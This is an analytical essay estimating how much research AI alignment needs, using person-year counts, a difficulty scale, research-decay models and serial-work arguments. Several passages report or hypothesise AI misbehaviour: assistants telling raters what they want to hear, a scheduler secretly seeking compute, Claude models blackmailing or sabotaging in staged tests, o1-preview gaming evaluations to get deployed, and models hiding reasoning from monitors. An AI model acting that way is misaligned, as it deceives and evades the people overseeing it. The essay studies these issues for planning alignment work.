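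Rocketry is a discouraging precedent. By 1954, people had put about 27,000 person-years into it, less than 1 percent of the eventual 3.5 million. Engineers could already have pointed to plenty of progress, including an American missile that had flown 200 miles. Dearnaley thinks alignment is further along today than rocketry was then, partly because stock market investors are betting heavily that companies can build and control AGI, and nobody was making a comparable bet on rockets. But investors may be confident about AGI without knowing much about alignment.

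People who put alignment near P versus NP on Olah's scale would reject the calculation altogether. Many of them think that most of the work so far will not help with superintelligence, and that success depends on an abstract advance that few people are working on. If so, the share of the work done is close to zero, and dividing by it gives no useful estimate. Dearnaley doubts this view because safety in most fields, such as aviation and nuclear power, comes from adding one precaution after another, but he accepts that he cannot disprove it.

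### Enough for a budget

One reader of the post objected that a person-year in the 2020s achieves more than one in the 1800s, because research spreads faster, tools are better, and a few exceptional people produce a large share of the results. Dearnaley agreed but replied that his 10 percent figure rests overwhelmingly on progress in the last five years or so, when researchers already had these advantages. This answers the objection to his total for alignment, but not to his comparison with steam engines. If a person-year today achieves as much as three Victorian ones, alignment has already received the equivalent of 11,000 to 81,000 Victorian person-years, possibly more than steam engine safety ever took, and it is still unfinished. Correcting for this would strengthen his claim that alignment is the harder problem.

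It is also difficult to choose a comparison. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed out that Apollo employed about 400,000 people, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation by himself. The commenter preferred more recent projects with a specific technical goal, such as the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers over 13 years. Even if all of them had worked on it full-time for all 13 years, the total would be only 39,000 person-years. The commenter concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. Someone else replied that putting in too little would be much worse than putting in too much.

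The best defence of such rough numbers is that they may still help a funder decide what to do, even if they are wrong by a factor of several. The reader who raised productivity thought that more careful modelling would not matter much, because the conclusion would almost certainly still be to speed up alignment work or pause AI development. Dearnaley puts the cost of Apollo at roughly $200 billion in today's money, which he considers expensive but entirely affordable. Good evidence that alignment was about the size of Apollo would justify far more funding, while a pause would be justified if alignment were convincingly shown to be impossible.

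His calculation of whether the field will finish in time strengthens the defence, because it does not use the range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. If the field keeps growing at 20 percent a year, in five years it will have done about two and a half times as much work as it has now. Work that is 10 percent done now would then be 25 percent done, and work that is 20 percent done would be 50 percent done, with AI systems helping on the detailed part under close supervision.

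If W is the work done so far, a field growing at 20 percent a year now does about 0.18W a year. If alignment is 10 percent done, 9W remains, and finishing in five years would require an average of 1.8W a year, about ten times the present rate. If it is 20 percent done, 4W remains, and finishing in five years would require an average of a little over four times the present rate. These multiples are the same whether W is 3,600 or 27,000 person-years.

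The required rate of work depends heavily on the percentage. If the true figure were 40 percent, which Dearnaley is fairly certain it is not, the field would need to average less than twice its present rate. If it were 1 percent, about where rocketry stood in 1954, the field would need to average more than a hundred times that rate. A funder can therefore tolerate much more disagreement about who counts as a safety researcher than about the percentage, which is a gut feeling.

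Dearnaley proposes raising the growth rate to 50 percent a year. He thinks this is possible because money is scarcer than willing people. Applications to MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to over 1,220 for summer 2024. At that 50 percent rate, the field would be more than seven times as large after five years. But since most of the new people would arrive late, the total work done would be only about four times today's total, and alignment would be 40 or 80 percent done.

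This calculation assumes that the total stays the same however quickly the field grows. Dearnaley expects such rapid hiring to cause "a lot of headaches and some inefficiency", and he would move some effort from research to training for now. If rapid growth added a quarter to the total, the 80 percent would fall to 64 percent.

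## Martin's difficulty scale and the capability level aimed at

Dearnaley's 10 percent is a share of the work needed to align early superintelligence. Someone who only wanted to align next year's models might be able to postpone most of that work. In *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Sammy Martin revised a scale that sorts possible levels of alignment difficulty by which technique would be enough. The scale doesn't include estimates of the person-years needed at each level.

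| Level | What would be enough | Why nothing simpler would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the AI a bad goal | Nothing simpler exists |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Crude instructions leave unusual cases uncovered |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, in which an AI supplies extra feedback | People's own feedback is not clear or rich enough |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not check unaided | The AI learns to say what its raters will believe |
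| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have improved | People need help to develop good enough oversight |
| 6 | Oversight combined with advanced interpretability | Deception survives even perfect feedback on behavior |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | The AI alters its internal processes to avoid detection |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Abilities jump too suddenly for safe experiments |
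| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of today's AI | No change to a deep learning system would align it |
| 10 | Nothing | Aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle |

Up to level 3, careful feedback on the AI's behavior is enough. From level 4 on, Martin assumes that an AI that understands its situation well will learn to please its raters. He imagines an assistant that answers truthfully whenever anybody can check. But when a user asks whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit, a question human experts cannot answer, it gives the answer its overseers would like. Nobody can penalize the lie until the policy has taken effect.

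At level 6 the AI is more patient and has a long-term goal. Martin's example is a factory scheduler whose goal is to get more computing power. It produces excellent schedules while secretly looking for a weakness in the factory's network and passing up smaller gains. Better tests of behavior would not expose it, so people would need to examine its internal workings. From level 8 on, Martin follows Nate Soares of MIRI in assuming a "sharp left turn", a sudden gain in ability that makes earlier techniques obsolete.

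### High impact tasks

Each level is a guess about the technique that "sufficiently powerful" AI would require, not a level of capability, so the scale doesn't specify how powerful the AI must be. Martin specifies this with a list of "high impact tasks" that would reduce the overall risk from AI by changing the strategic situation. They include securing a computer system against any attacker, producing self-spreading vaccines to counter a biological weapon, and using robots and drones to run a large part of the economy and the military. People have solved the problem when they have AI that can do enough of these tasks to remove most of the risk, and can trust it to do them.

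The listed tasks require very different levels of capability. Defending computer networks, for example, presumably takes a less capable AI than building self-replicating nanotechnology. Two planners who both say they want "enough alignment to be safe" may therefore be aiming at very different systems.

Martin thinks that the tasks, the AI's architecture and the feedback it receives logically determine whether the AI will behave as intended, so a clairvoyant who was given all three could answer yes or no. He suggests measuring difficulty by how large or complex the training data must be for the AI to behave as intended. Alignment is fairly easy if modest additions to the feedback are enough for much harder tasks, and hard if each harder task needs disproportionately more complex feedback. Either way, difficulty is a curve, with a different requirement for each capability level.

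Stephen McAleese, whose headcounts Dearnaley used, proposed plotting the difficulty of the tasks and the complexity of the feedback on separate axes. Martin prefers a single scale because people's views on the two tend to go together. Those who expect alignment to be hard also worry more about other developers releasing dangerous systems, so they think only a very powerful AI could protect against them. A single scale is a reasonable way to summarize opinions, but separate axes would be more useful to a planner, who has some choice about which tasks to aim for but none about how much feedback a given task requires.

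### The cost curve

Martin expects the same amount of progress to take much more effort at level 7 than at level 3. The techniques are more elaborate, and because researchers cannot yet observe the failures they are trying to prevent, they have to study toy models that may not be representative. Checking the results also takes more effort. At low levels, good scores on tests of truthfulness and refusal may be enough, but at high levels even long, realistic simulations combined with probes of the AI's internals could give false reassurance. Martin describes the effort needed for both research and checking as growing exponentially but gives no figures.

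Suppose, for illustration, that level 1 takes 100 person-years and each further level takes three times as many as the one before. Level 4 then takes 2,700 person-years and level 6 takes 24,300. The first four levels take 4,000 in total, and all six take 36,400.

Adding up the levels assumes that easier work helps with harder work, or at least does no harm, but Martin is not sure of this. If learning from human feedback is not enough, improving it may mainly hide the remaining problems while making AI more capable. A person-year spent that way could increase the amount of work still needed. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a person-year may not be enough to reach the threshold, but it never raises the threshold.

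One reader of Martin's post objected that AI could do some of the work. Constitutional AI seems much more complex than learning from human feedback, yet companies may not find it much harder to use, because an AI supplies much of the feedback. The reader later sketched two extremes. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with difficulty, and automation might reduce this to linear growth. In the best case, automation does all of the extra work, so human effort is the same at every level. If the first level took 100 person-years and each later level took 100 more than the one before, all six would take 2,100 person-years. If every level took 100, the total would be 600, about a sixtieth of the original total.

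Martin replied that his curve assumes no AI assistance, which he acknowledged is unrealistic. He left it out because automating alignment research is itself a high-impact task. If people can hand over that task completely, the relevant difficulty is that of aligning the AI they hand it to.

Martin gives an example in which people use scalable oversight, the level 4 technique, to align an AI that then fully automates the interpretability work of level 6. The system aligned using that work develops an impregnable cyber-defense, gives strategic advice and finds unaligned AIs on the internet. He rates the actual difficulty in this case as 4. In the illustrative figures, people do 4,000 person-years of work to get a result that would have taken them 36,400 by themselves.

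### Does a more capable AI need new methods?

The curve is steep only if the methods that align one AI stop working on a more capable one. Hubinger expects this to happen. Developers currently find misbehavior, change the training and look again. If nobody can check an AI's work, developers will need a training process they trust before they use it, which he calls "one-shotting" alignment. Repeating the current process more times would not give them such a training process.

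He also argues that greater capability changes which characters training favors. A language model can imitate many characters, including the AIs of science fiction and its best guess at a real superintelligence. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly and gets little reward for it, so training favors the fictional AIs, whose misbehavior, such as blackmail, is easy to spot. As the model improves, imitating a superintelligence starts to get more reward. If that character is misaligned, it could be much better at hiding its misalignment.

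Hubinger therefore wants work on methods that do not depend on judging behavior. Interpretability, for example, might detect a model thinking about how to appear aligned. A more capable model may put on a more convincing act in a test, but it is not clear that it will be any better at avoiding such thoughts. He would also try training methods on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned, since the researchers then know what a good method should fix.

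A commenter on Dickens's steam engine essay took the opposite view, arguing that if current approaches work, superintelligence will be a larger version of the systems just before it, and developers will have already trained many of those. The commenter granted that a new and catastrophic problem could appear at any step, but did not think this made one likely at every step, especially when the last few steps had produced none.

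The best-documented evidence that alignment training can carry over comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They studied older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in staged dilemmas by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on various sets of text and counted how often it still misbehaved.

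| Extra training data | Tokens | Average misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists temptations much like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in its answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the test least, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet training on it worked as well as training on the largest set, with one twenty-eighth of the tokens, and the model did better on a broader set of alignment tests. In a separate experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In smaller models, the benefits of the constitution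 documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results also count against Martin's suggestion to measure difficulty by the amount of training data. The model and the test stayed the same, but the amount of data needed varied by a factor of 28 depending on what the researchers put in it.

The experiments show that the methods carry over from one kind of situation to another, which doesn't establish that they carry over to a more capable AI. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every Claude model released from Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also think the model misbehaved because it treated each test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs in its original training text. Hubinger, a coauthor of the paper, considers that kind of character easy to deal with.

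More recent figures also support the view that methods carry over. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, pointed out that the company's automated misalignment scores fall as its models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If methods failed as soon as models became more capable, one would expect the scores to rise. But Kaplan warned that the models' growing awareness of being tested makes the scores harder to interpret.

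Testing has carried over less well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that a test which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so the company has to keep rebuilding its tests. The old tests still have some value, since in one recent study the models that scored better also tended to behave better in real use. But OpenAI warns that evidence that justifies confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

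Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be losing effectiveness as models become more capable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic's interpretability team is now putting more effort into monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Greater capability seems to have made this new work necessary, and the work involves the type of technique that Martin placed at level 6.

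The failures may be moving up the scale too. In 2024 Martin knew of no failure at level 4 or above outside constructed tests. The nearest case was OpenAI's o1-preview, which testers had told to put one goal above everything else. It chose the strategy the testers wanted to see so that they would deploy it, and planned to pursue its goal afterwards. By December 2026, Lindsey's list of notable real incidents included attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

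This evidence supports the part of Martin's curve about checking better than the part about training. Some training methods have kept working across several generations of models, although nobody has tried them on superintelligence. Tests and monitors have needed replacing over the same period. A planner should probably expect each large gain in capability to require new work on checking, even if the training methods keep working.

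### Using a weaker AI to align a stronger one

Martin's example is a version of a plan that many AI developers already have. Michael Dickens calls this plan "alignment bootstrapping" in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* Developers build an AI that can do AI research but is not powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. They then use it to speed up alignment research, hoping to speed it up enough to solve the remaining problems. Dickens finds this approach central to the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and to several plans by individual researchers.

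The plan saves people work only if the helper is easier to align than the system it helps with. Soares doubts it would be. According to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a summary of an exchange in late 2022, he thinks there are deep reasons why training an AI to do research that makes a real difference, including alignment research, would be dangerous. In Martin's terms, a helper good enough to automate level 6 might need level 6 techniques, in which case the saving would disappear.

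Hubinger calls the plan very good but does not think it removes the need for people to work on the hard problems. He shares some of Soares's concern, since aligning the helper might require solving some of those problems first. Automation is also gradual, so much of the research may still need people when the hard problems arrive. And people who have not worked on those problems will not know what to ask the helper for or be able to judge how well it is doing.

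But the helper may not have to be fully aligned. Hubinger supports "control", which means making it as hard as possible for a misaligned AI to sabotage the research it is doing. Within some range of capability, people could then get useful work from an AI they do not trust. The helper could therefore take fewer resources than Martin's example suggests, though the safeguards would also take resources.

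The table below applies these possibilities to the illustrative figures, in which levels 5 and 6 together take 32,400 person-years. The final system is the same in every row.

| What the helper contributes | Person-years of human work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36,400 |
| All the work at levels 5 and 6, which nobody needs to check | 4,000 |
| The same work, but checking it takes people a tenth as long as doing it | 7,240 |
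| The same work, but checking it takes people half as long as doing it | 20,200 |
| Nothing, because aligning the helper already requires level 6 techniques | 36,400 |

Dickens questions whether the plan would work at all. In *alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025), he argues that companies face a problem of unknown difficulty, intend to solve it with a method nobody has used, and would cause a catastrophe if they failed. He compares them to a NASA that wants to reach the Moon before anyone has invented metalworking. Its engineers don't know what material could withstand burning rocket fuel, but they are encouraged because they used to build rockets from maple and now use oak.

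He thinks the strongest defense is that a company that refused the risk would only leave superintelligence to competitors with worse methods. He still disagrees with it, and complains that companies do not say this openly. In the later steam engine essay, Dickens accepts for the sake of argument that alignment is easy. That removes the unknown difficulty, but the method is still untried and failure would still be catastrophic. He adds that the more work people hand to AI, the harder it is to tell whether the work is any good.

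One reader replied that Dickens had overlooked important reasons for hope, and that showing a plan to be risky does not show that it will probably fail. Most people who work on alignment, including this reader, already consider the risk unacceptably high. Another reader asked whether an imperfectly aligned helper might want to become better aligned, and treat its own faults as bad habits to break. Someone answered that it would correct itself toward whatever goal its training had given it, and would defend that goal even if it were slightly wrong.

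The reply about probability seems right, since nothing in Dickens's argument shows that the chance of failure is above one half. But the objection still matters for estimating the work required. If the helper makes a mistake that nobody catches, people will have spent 4,000 person-years without getting an aligned system. Saying that this route takes people one-ninth as much work as doing everything themselves would be misleading unless both are about equally likely to succeed.

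### One target, several costs

Naming a capability level narrows the question. Aligning a chatbot should cost less than aligning a superintelligence, so a distribution that covers both has to be very wide. But even for the same final system, the cost depends on who does the work and how much of it people have to check. In the table above, which uses invented figures, it varies by a factor of nine.

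The amount of work needed also depends on what the system is for. Suppose an AI aligned at level 4 can secure the world's computer networks and expose unaligned AIs, and this removes most of the risk. People could then stop after 4,000 person-years, or put off building anything more capable. If the same AI can only do research, they still need the more capable system it is helping them build. The training paradigm also matters. Martin suggests that constitutional AI might be enough for a language model but fail on an equally capable system trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

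Someone who wants a single figure could define the cost of a target as the cost of the cheapest route that reaches it with acceptable risk. That is well defined, at least if everyone agrees on how much risk is acceptable. But the cheapest route may depend on a helper that does not exist yet. A funder who needs an aligned system before the helper arrives would have to pay people to do the work at levels 5 and 6, while one who can wait might not.

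## Cook and Corlouer's model and changes of training paradigm

In Cotton-Barratt's model, a person-year of work counts toward the threshold forever. But a change of training paradigm could make years of finished work useless. Cook and Corlouer (2022) allowed for this in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which models when funders should spend money on making AGI go well. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year. The actual rate at the time was at most 3 percent.

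The funder in their model buys research and influence over AI developers, and each builds up a stock. The research stock, R, consists of technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models that people can deploy. Its unit is an amount of effort, adjusted so that an expert's hour counts for more than a novice's and work that is no longer useful counts for nothing. The stock changes at the rate

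dR/dt = x^η · R^α + λR

The first term is new research, and the second is the yearly gain or loss in the value of old research.

| Symbol | Meaning | Guess in 2022 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Yearly spending on research | The funder's choice | – |
| η | How much more research extra spending buys | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| α | How the existing stock affects the price of new research | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
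| λ | Rate at which the existing stock gains or loses relevance | −0.03 | −0.2 to −0.01 |

With η at 0.3, doubling a year's spending multiplies that year's new research by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. A positive α means research gets cheaper as the stock of research grows, perhaps because researchers find smaller questions that more people can work on at once, while a negative α means it gets more expensive, for instance because newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. Cook and Corlouer could not tell which effect was larger, so they chose zero for α. Doubling the stock would double what a dollar buys at one end of their range and cut it by almost two-thirds at the other.

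These numbers are guesses by Cook, who says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more", and Corlouer does not necessarily endorse them. One reader who checked the model also found mistakes that seemed large enough to make its spending recommendations unreliable. The reader's example concerns a different part of the model, which covers last-minute spending just before AGI arrives. The equation for R is still a useful way to see what happens to a total cost when research can go out of date.

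### How fast research loses relevance

To choose λ, Cook asked what fraction of research on the large language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. He guessed between 1 and 30 percent. If a fraction f is still useful after t years, then λ = ln(f)/t. The published version gives −0.12 for both 1 and 30 percent, which cannot be right. With the 38 years in its formula, 1 percent does give −0.12, but 30 percent gives −0.032, close to the −0.03 that Cook adopted.

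The 38 years are a more important mistake, because 2050 is only 28 years after 2022. Over 28 years, his guess implies a λ between −0.16 and −0.043. The value he adopted would leave 43 percent of the research useful in 2050, which is more than his most optimistic figure. One could still defend that value, since his question was only about research on language models and other alignment work may last longer.

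The half-life, the time it takes for half of the stock to lose its relevance, is ln 2 divided by the size of λ.

| λ | Where the value comes from | Half-life | Still useful after 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | Slow end of the 90% range | 69 years | 76% |
| −0.03 | Cook's guess | 23 years | 43% |
| −0.043 | 30 percent useful in 2050 | 16 years | 30% |
| −0.16 | 1 percent useful in 2050 | 4 years | 1% |
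| −0.2 | Fast end of the 90% range | 3.5 years | 0.4% |

At the fastest rate, more than half of what alignment researchers knew at the start of 2023 would already be out of date, while at the slowest, hardly any of it would be. A single rate also doesn't capture that some kinds of knowledge go out of date faster than others. A study of one model's quirks may be worthless within a year or two, but a researcher who has learned how to run such studies can run them on the next model.

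### What decay does to a total

Suppose alignment counts as solved when R reaches 100 units, R starts at zero, and the funder spends $100 million a year. Cook and Corlouer measure money in millions of dollars, so this buys 100^0.3, or about 4, units of new research a year.

| λ | Years to reach 100 units | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | $2.5 billion |
| −0.01 | 29 | $2.9 billion |
| −0.03 | 47 | $4.7 billion |
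| −0.043 | Never | No limit |

In the last row, the stock levels off at about 93 units, where each year's new research only replaces research that has lost its relevance. The funder can go on paying for centuries without solving the problem. In Cotton-Barratt's model, by contrast, anybody who keeps paying eventually solves it if a solution exists. Dividing by 38 years gives −0.03 and dividing by 28 gives −0.043, so a subtraction error can change whether this program ever succeeds.

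Part of the budget only maintains the stock. With α at zero, keeping R where it is takes yearly spending of

x = (|λ|R)^(1/η)

At λ = −0.03 and η = 0.3, maintaining 50 units costs about $4 million a year, maintaining 100 costs $39 million and maintaining 200 costs $390 million. Each doubling of the stock multiplies the annual cost by about ten because the funder must produce twice as much new research every year, and doubling spending raises annual output by only 23 percent. The cost would instead multiply by about 3 if η were 0.6 and by about 1,000 if η were 0.1.

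Maintenance also continues after people reach the target if the AI system they are preparing for has not arrived yet. A funder who stops paying at 100 units will have 74 ten years later, and one who wants to stay at 100 must pay $39 million a year until the system arrives. With decay, alignment would be less like the one-off problems Cotton-Barratt had in mind, because its total cost would depend on how long the system takes to arrive.

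### Getting the fixed cost back

Cotton-Barratt's model is a special case of this one. If η is 1 and both α and λ are zero, the equation becomes dR/dt = x. Every dollar then adds the same amount to the stock, whenever the funder spends it, and nothing leaves, so the stock is the total spent so far. We also have to ignore influence and assume that success arrives at a single level of R, whereas in Cook and Corlouer's model the chance of success rises gradually along an S-shaped curve. D is then the amount of money that brings R to that single level.

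The cost can be fixed without the condition on α, although Cotton-Barratt's version needs that condition to make all resources interchangeable. Suppose η is 1, λ is zero, and the funder wants to go from 25 units to 100. This costs $75 million if α is 0, $10 million if α is 0.5, and $583 million if α is −0.5. In each case the total is the same on any schedule because, even if the price of research changes along the way, every schedule passes through the same prices in the same order.

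The other two conditions do matter. If η is below 1, a dollar buys less when the funder spends a lot in one year, so spending faster raises the total cost. If λ is below zero, a dollar buys less when the funder spends it long before AGI arrives, because some of the research will be out of date by then. Cook and Corlouer explain how to switch off most features of their model, including this decay, but even the simplest version they write out keeps η at 0.3. They evidently considered diminishing returns harder to leave out than decay.

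### Horses and language models

Many AI safety researchers work on problems that they expect advanced AI to have and can already investigate in today's systems. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, a write-up of a London conference session, calls this the machine learning approach to safety. Participants examined the assumptions behind the approach using a 2018 blog post about what its author called the "paradigmatic gap". The blogger questioned whether solutions found in current systems will still apply when the most serious risks arrive.

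The author's example is New York in the 1890s, which had more than 100,000 working horses. Their manure polluted the air, flooded the streets when it rained and attracted flies that spread typhoid. A city planner could have tried to limit the number of horses or to clean up after them, and would probably have chosen to clean up. Then cars replaced horses, which ended the problem but brought new dangers that nobody in the 1890s could have prepared for.

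A change of paradigm can waste safety work in two ways, according to the post. The problem may disappear, as the manure did, or it may remain while the old solution stops working. Cars run people over, as horses did, but today's safety measures, such as stop lights and airbags, look nothing like the methods for dealing with a runaway horse. Several readers replied that safety research might survive such a change. The author agreed that the most philosophical work might, but was not convinced that research on current systems would.

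AI has since changed in a way that tests this argument. In 2018 many safety researchers were thinking about agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, such as the systems that had mastered Go and Atari games. Today they mostly study language models, which get the bulk of their abilities from predicting text.

Some earlier work carried over very well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed modern reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 by having people compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Companies later used the same basic method to turn language models into chatbots. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, dates from 2018. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes recent experiments with debate as encouraging progress.

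Other work raised questions that are still relevant but produced little that people could use directly. In 2017 DeepMind researchers published a set of tiny grid worlds for testing whether an agent behaves safely. One tests whether the agent acts differently when its supervisor is away. That is still among the most important questions about language models, but an agent's behavior in a grid world reveals little about how a chatbot would behave. MIRI had hoped for a mathematical approach based on subjects such as decision theory. It now seems to focus less on mathematics and more on persuading people to pause AI development.

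The record therefore supports a negative λ, but we can't estimate its size. The cases that come to mind are successes, and nobody seems to have counted how many alignment papers from the 2010s still matter. General methods and well-chosen questions appear to have lasted longer than detailed solutions, as the 2018 author would have expected. But reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technical method for the systems of its day, became one of the most widely used alignment techniques, although that author doubted that this type of work would last.

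It was also hard to predict what would change. The post lists features of machine learning that might become obsolete within decades, including reinforcement learning, gradual adjustment of a network's parameters, and training a system first and deploying it afterwards. All three are still in use. The shift to language models changed which safety problems mattered without removing any of them.

### Is another shift certain?

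In an exchange between two alignment researchers, one says it is extremely obvious that a new paradigm will invalidate large amounts of alignment work before superintelligence. This researcher is unsure only whether that will happen before or after AI takes over most of the research. The other replies that this isn't obvious at all, because people might hand over all technical and strategic work to AI systems built and aligned with current methods. The second researcher thinks careful use of those methods could bring the risk from handing over to superintelligence down to perhaps 25 percent, or considerably lower.

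Part of the disagreement is about what counts as superintelligence. Both researchers expect a planet-sized computer to run on something very different from today's machine learning, but they disagree about the first systems that are far more able than people. The second researcher believes developers could build such systems by scaling up current methods, though they would probably find something better on the way. The first eventually grants that someone could try this by rejecting every opportunity to change paradigm, but considers it very unlikely.

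I find the reply persuasive that a change of paradigm is not certain, because it describes at least one route to superintelligence without one, although that route may require developers to pass up more competitive designs. A planner should still treat a change as quite possible, which is hard to represent with a constant λ because the change would happen all at once.

Suppose that each year brings a 5 percent chance of a new paradigm, and that each new paradigm makes 60 percent of existing research irrelevant. The average loss is 3 percent a year, the same as in Cook's guess. After 28 years, there is a 24 percent chance that no shift has happened and all of today's research is still useful, a 35 percent chance that one shift has left 40 percent of it useful, and a 41 percent chance that two or more shifts have left 16 percent or less. Under Cook's smooth decay, 43 percent would still be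 useful. A funder who planned for 43 percent would be about right if exactly one shift happened, and badly wrong in the other two-thirds of cases.

### Losing a method without a new paradigm

Research can also lose relevance while the paradigm stays the same. Information passes through a language model's layers in one direction, so to use a result in another pass, the model has to write it out as text and read it back in. Long chains of reasoning therefore used to appear in writing, where people or other AI systems could check them. In August 2022, a researcher proposed using this written reasoning for oversight, and less than a week later somebody else warned that it might not last.

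In March 2026, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* listed readable reasoning as a piece of luck that had not yet run out. That had begun to change by December, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests new models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Newer models, like Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more hard problems without writing down their reasoning. The institute had warned in May that oversight was likely to erode. In the technical report behind the December findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties are weakening faster than they anticipated.

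These monitors still work to some extent, and no one has measured how much of their value has been lost. But if a method first proposed in 2022 lost half its value by 2027, its λ would be about −0.14, a far faster decline than Cook's −0.03. The training methods in the previous section held up better across generations of Claude models. A planner using the equation would probably do best with separate rates, a fast one for monitoring and a slower one for training.

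### When a new paradigm makes alignment cheaper

A new paradigm can also make alignment easier. Dearnaley argues in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* that the arrival of language models was mostly good news, because they are fairly easy to align. He had been following the field since 2009, and his estimate of the chance of disaster has fallen by at least half. He attributes a noticeable part of that fall to language models not having certain problems.

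One such problem was how to give an AI human values by writing them into the formula for its reward. Dearnaley roughly estimates that even a passable description of those values would take about a gigabyte, far too much to write by hand. Language models learn about human values from ordinary text, so nobody has to write that description.

Another worry was that an AI might understand the world through concepts so alien that people could not give it instructions. Researchers used to discuss how to write a program that tells an AI to fill a box with as much diamond as possible, when the AI may have no concept of "diamond" or "box". People can now make this request to a language model in ordinary words, even with typing errors, and the model may ask whether industrial-grade diamond is acceptable.

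Language models have also brought problems that few people had discussed before. Researchers had worried that an AI would resist correction of its goals, but a language model's goals are often too easy to change. A user can talk a model into playing a different character, including one that helps with things its developer has forbidden. Dearnaley cites a mathematical proof that developers can never prevent this completely. He still thinks that exchanging the old problems for the new ones was good overall.

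The equation for R cannot represent this kind of change properly, because a negative λ shrinks the stock of research but leaves the target unchanged. When a problem disappears, the work on it becomes irrelevant, but that work is also no longer needed. Suppose people have 40 units of research and need 100, and a new paradigm makes half of their research irrelevant. If they still need 100 units, they have 80 to go rather than 60. But if the new systems are easier to align and 50 units would be enough, they have only 30 to go, despite losing the same 20 units.

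The next change of paradigm could make alignment easier or harder. If a later type of AI can consult a language model, as Dearnaley assumes, an aligned language model could at least answer its questions about human values. He warns against switching to a type of AI that can't consult one, since the older problems would come back. He also thinks a switch would probably slow AI development for a while and give researchers some unexpected extra time.

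Alignment funders have little say in which training paradigm AI companies use. A company might change how it trains its models because the new method is cheaper or produces models that are better at software engineering. The change could add thousands of person-years to the work needed to solve alignment, or remove them, even if funders spend the same amount on alignment research.

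## Soares's serial research and the deadline

Funders have almost as little influence over when AGI arrives as over how companies build it. Nate Soares uses a toy model to explain why the arrival date could matter more than the budget.

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them all at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each. The research within each chunk is "serial", meaning that every step depends on the one before, so adding people does not speed it up. Four people could work on the four chunks at the same time, but they would still need at least 25 years.

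If AGI is 26 years away, all the work can be finished with a year to spare. If something brings AGI two years closer, the same people will have done 900 + 4 × 24 = 996 of the 1,000 person-years by the deadline, but all four chunks will still be incomplete. The remaining four person-years would cost almost nothing, but no amount of money can get them done in time.

Success therefore takes 1,000 person-years if the deadline is at least 25 years away, and no amount of labor is enough if it is sooner. A planner who knows that the work takes 1,000 person-years, and has money for 5,000, still cannot tell whether that is enough without knowing the deadline.

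The person-year total also leaves out the order in which the work must be done. The job would take 30 years if the parallel work could begin only after the four chunks were complete, and 100 if the chunks had to be done one after another. Soares thinks it more realistic that 1,800 people would work on the parallel part for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. It would then take 18,000 person-years to get 900 useful ones, and the shortest possible schedule would still be 25 years.

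### Which research is serial?

As a rule of thumb, Soares considers work more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave. Many people could study an artificial mind at once, each looking at a different part. Work is more serial when it needs a theory of how minds pursue goals, or the right concepts for thinking about them.

He compares the serial part to general relativity, and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required someone to withdraw for several years and rethink the basic ideas. He also believes that technical fields often form around slightly wrong concepts, and that only a new generation has both the training and the youth to see the problem differently and replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough however many people join, and he calls even 25 years optimistic.

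These examples are among the most famous conceptual advances in science, so they are weak evidence of how often a problem needs one. Researchers have solved some alignment puzzles quickly, including why training on insecure code can make a model malicious. But Soares could reply that this was parallel work, and that the serial work has barely begun.

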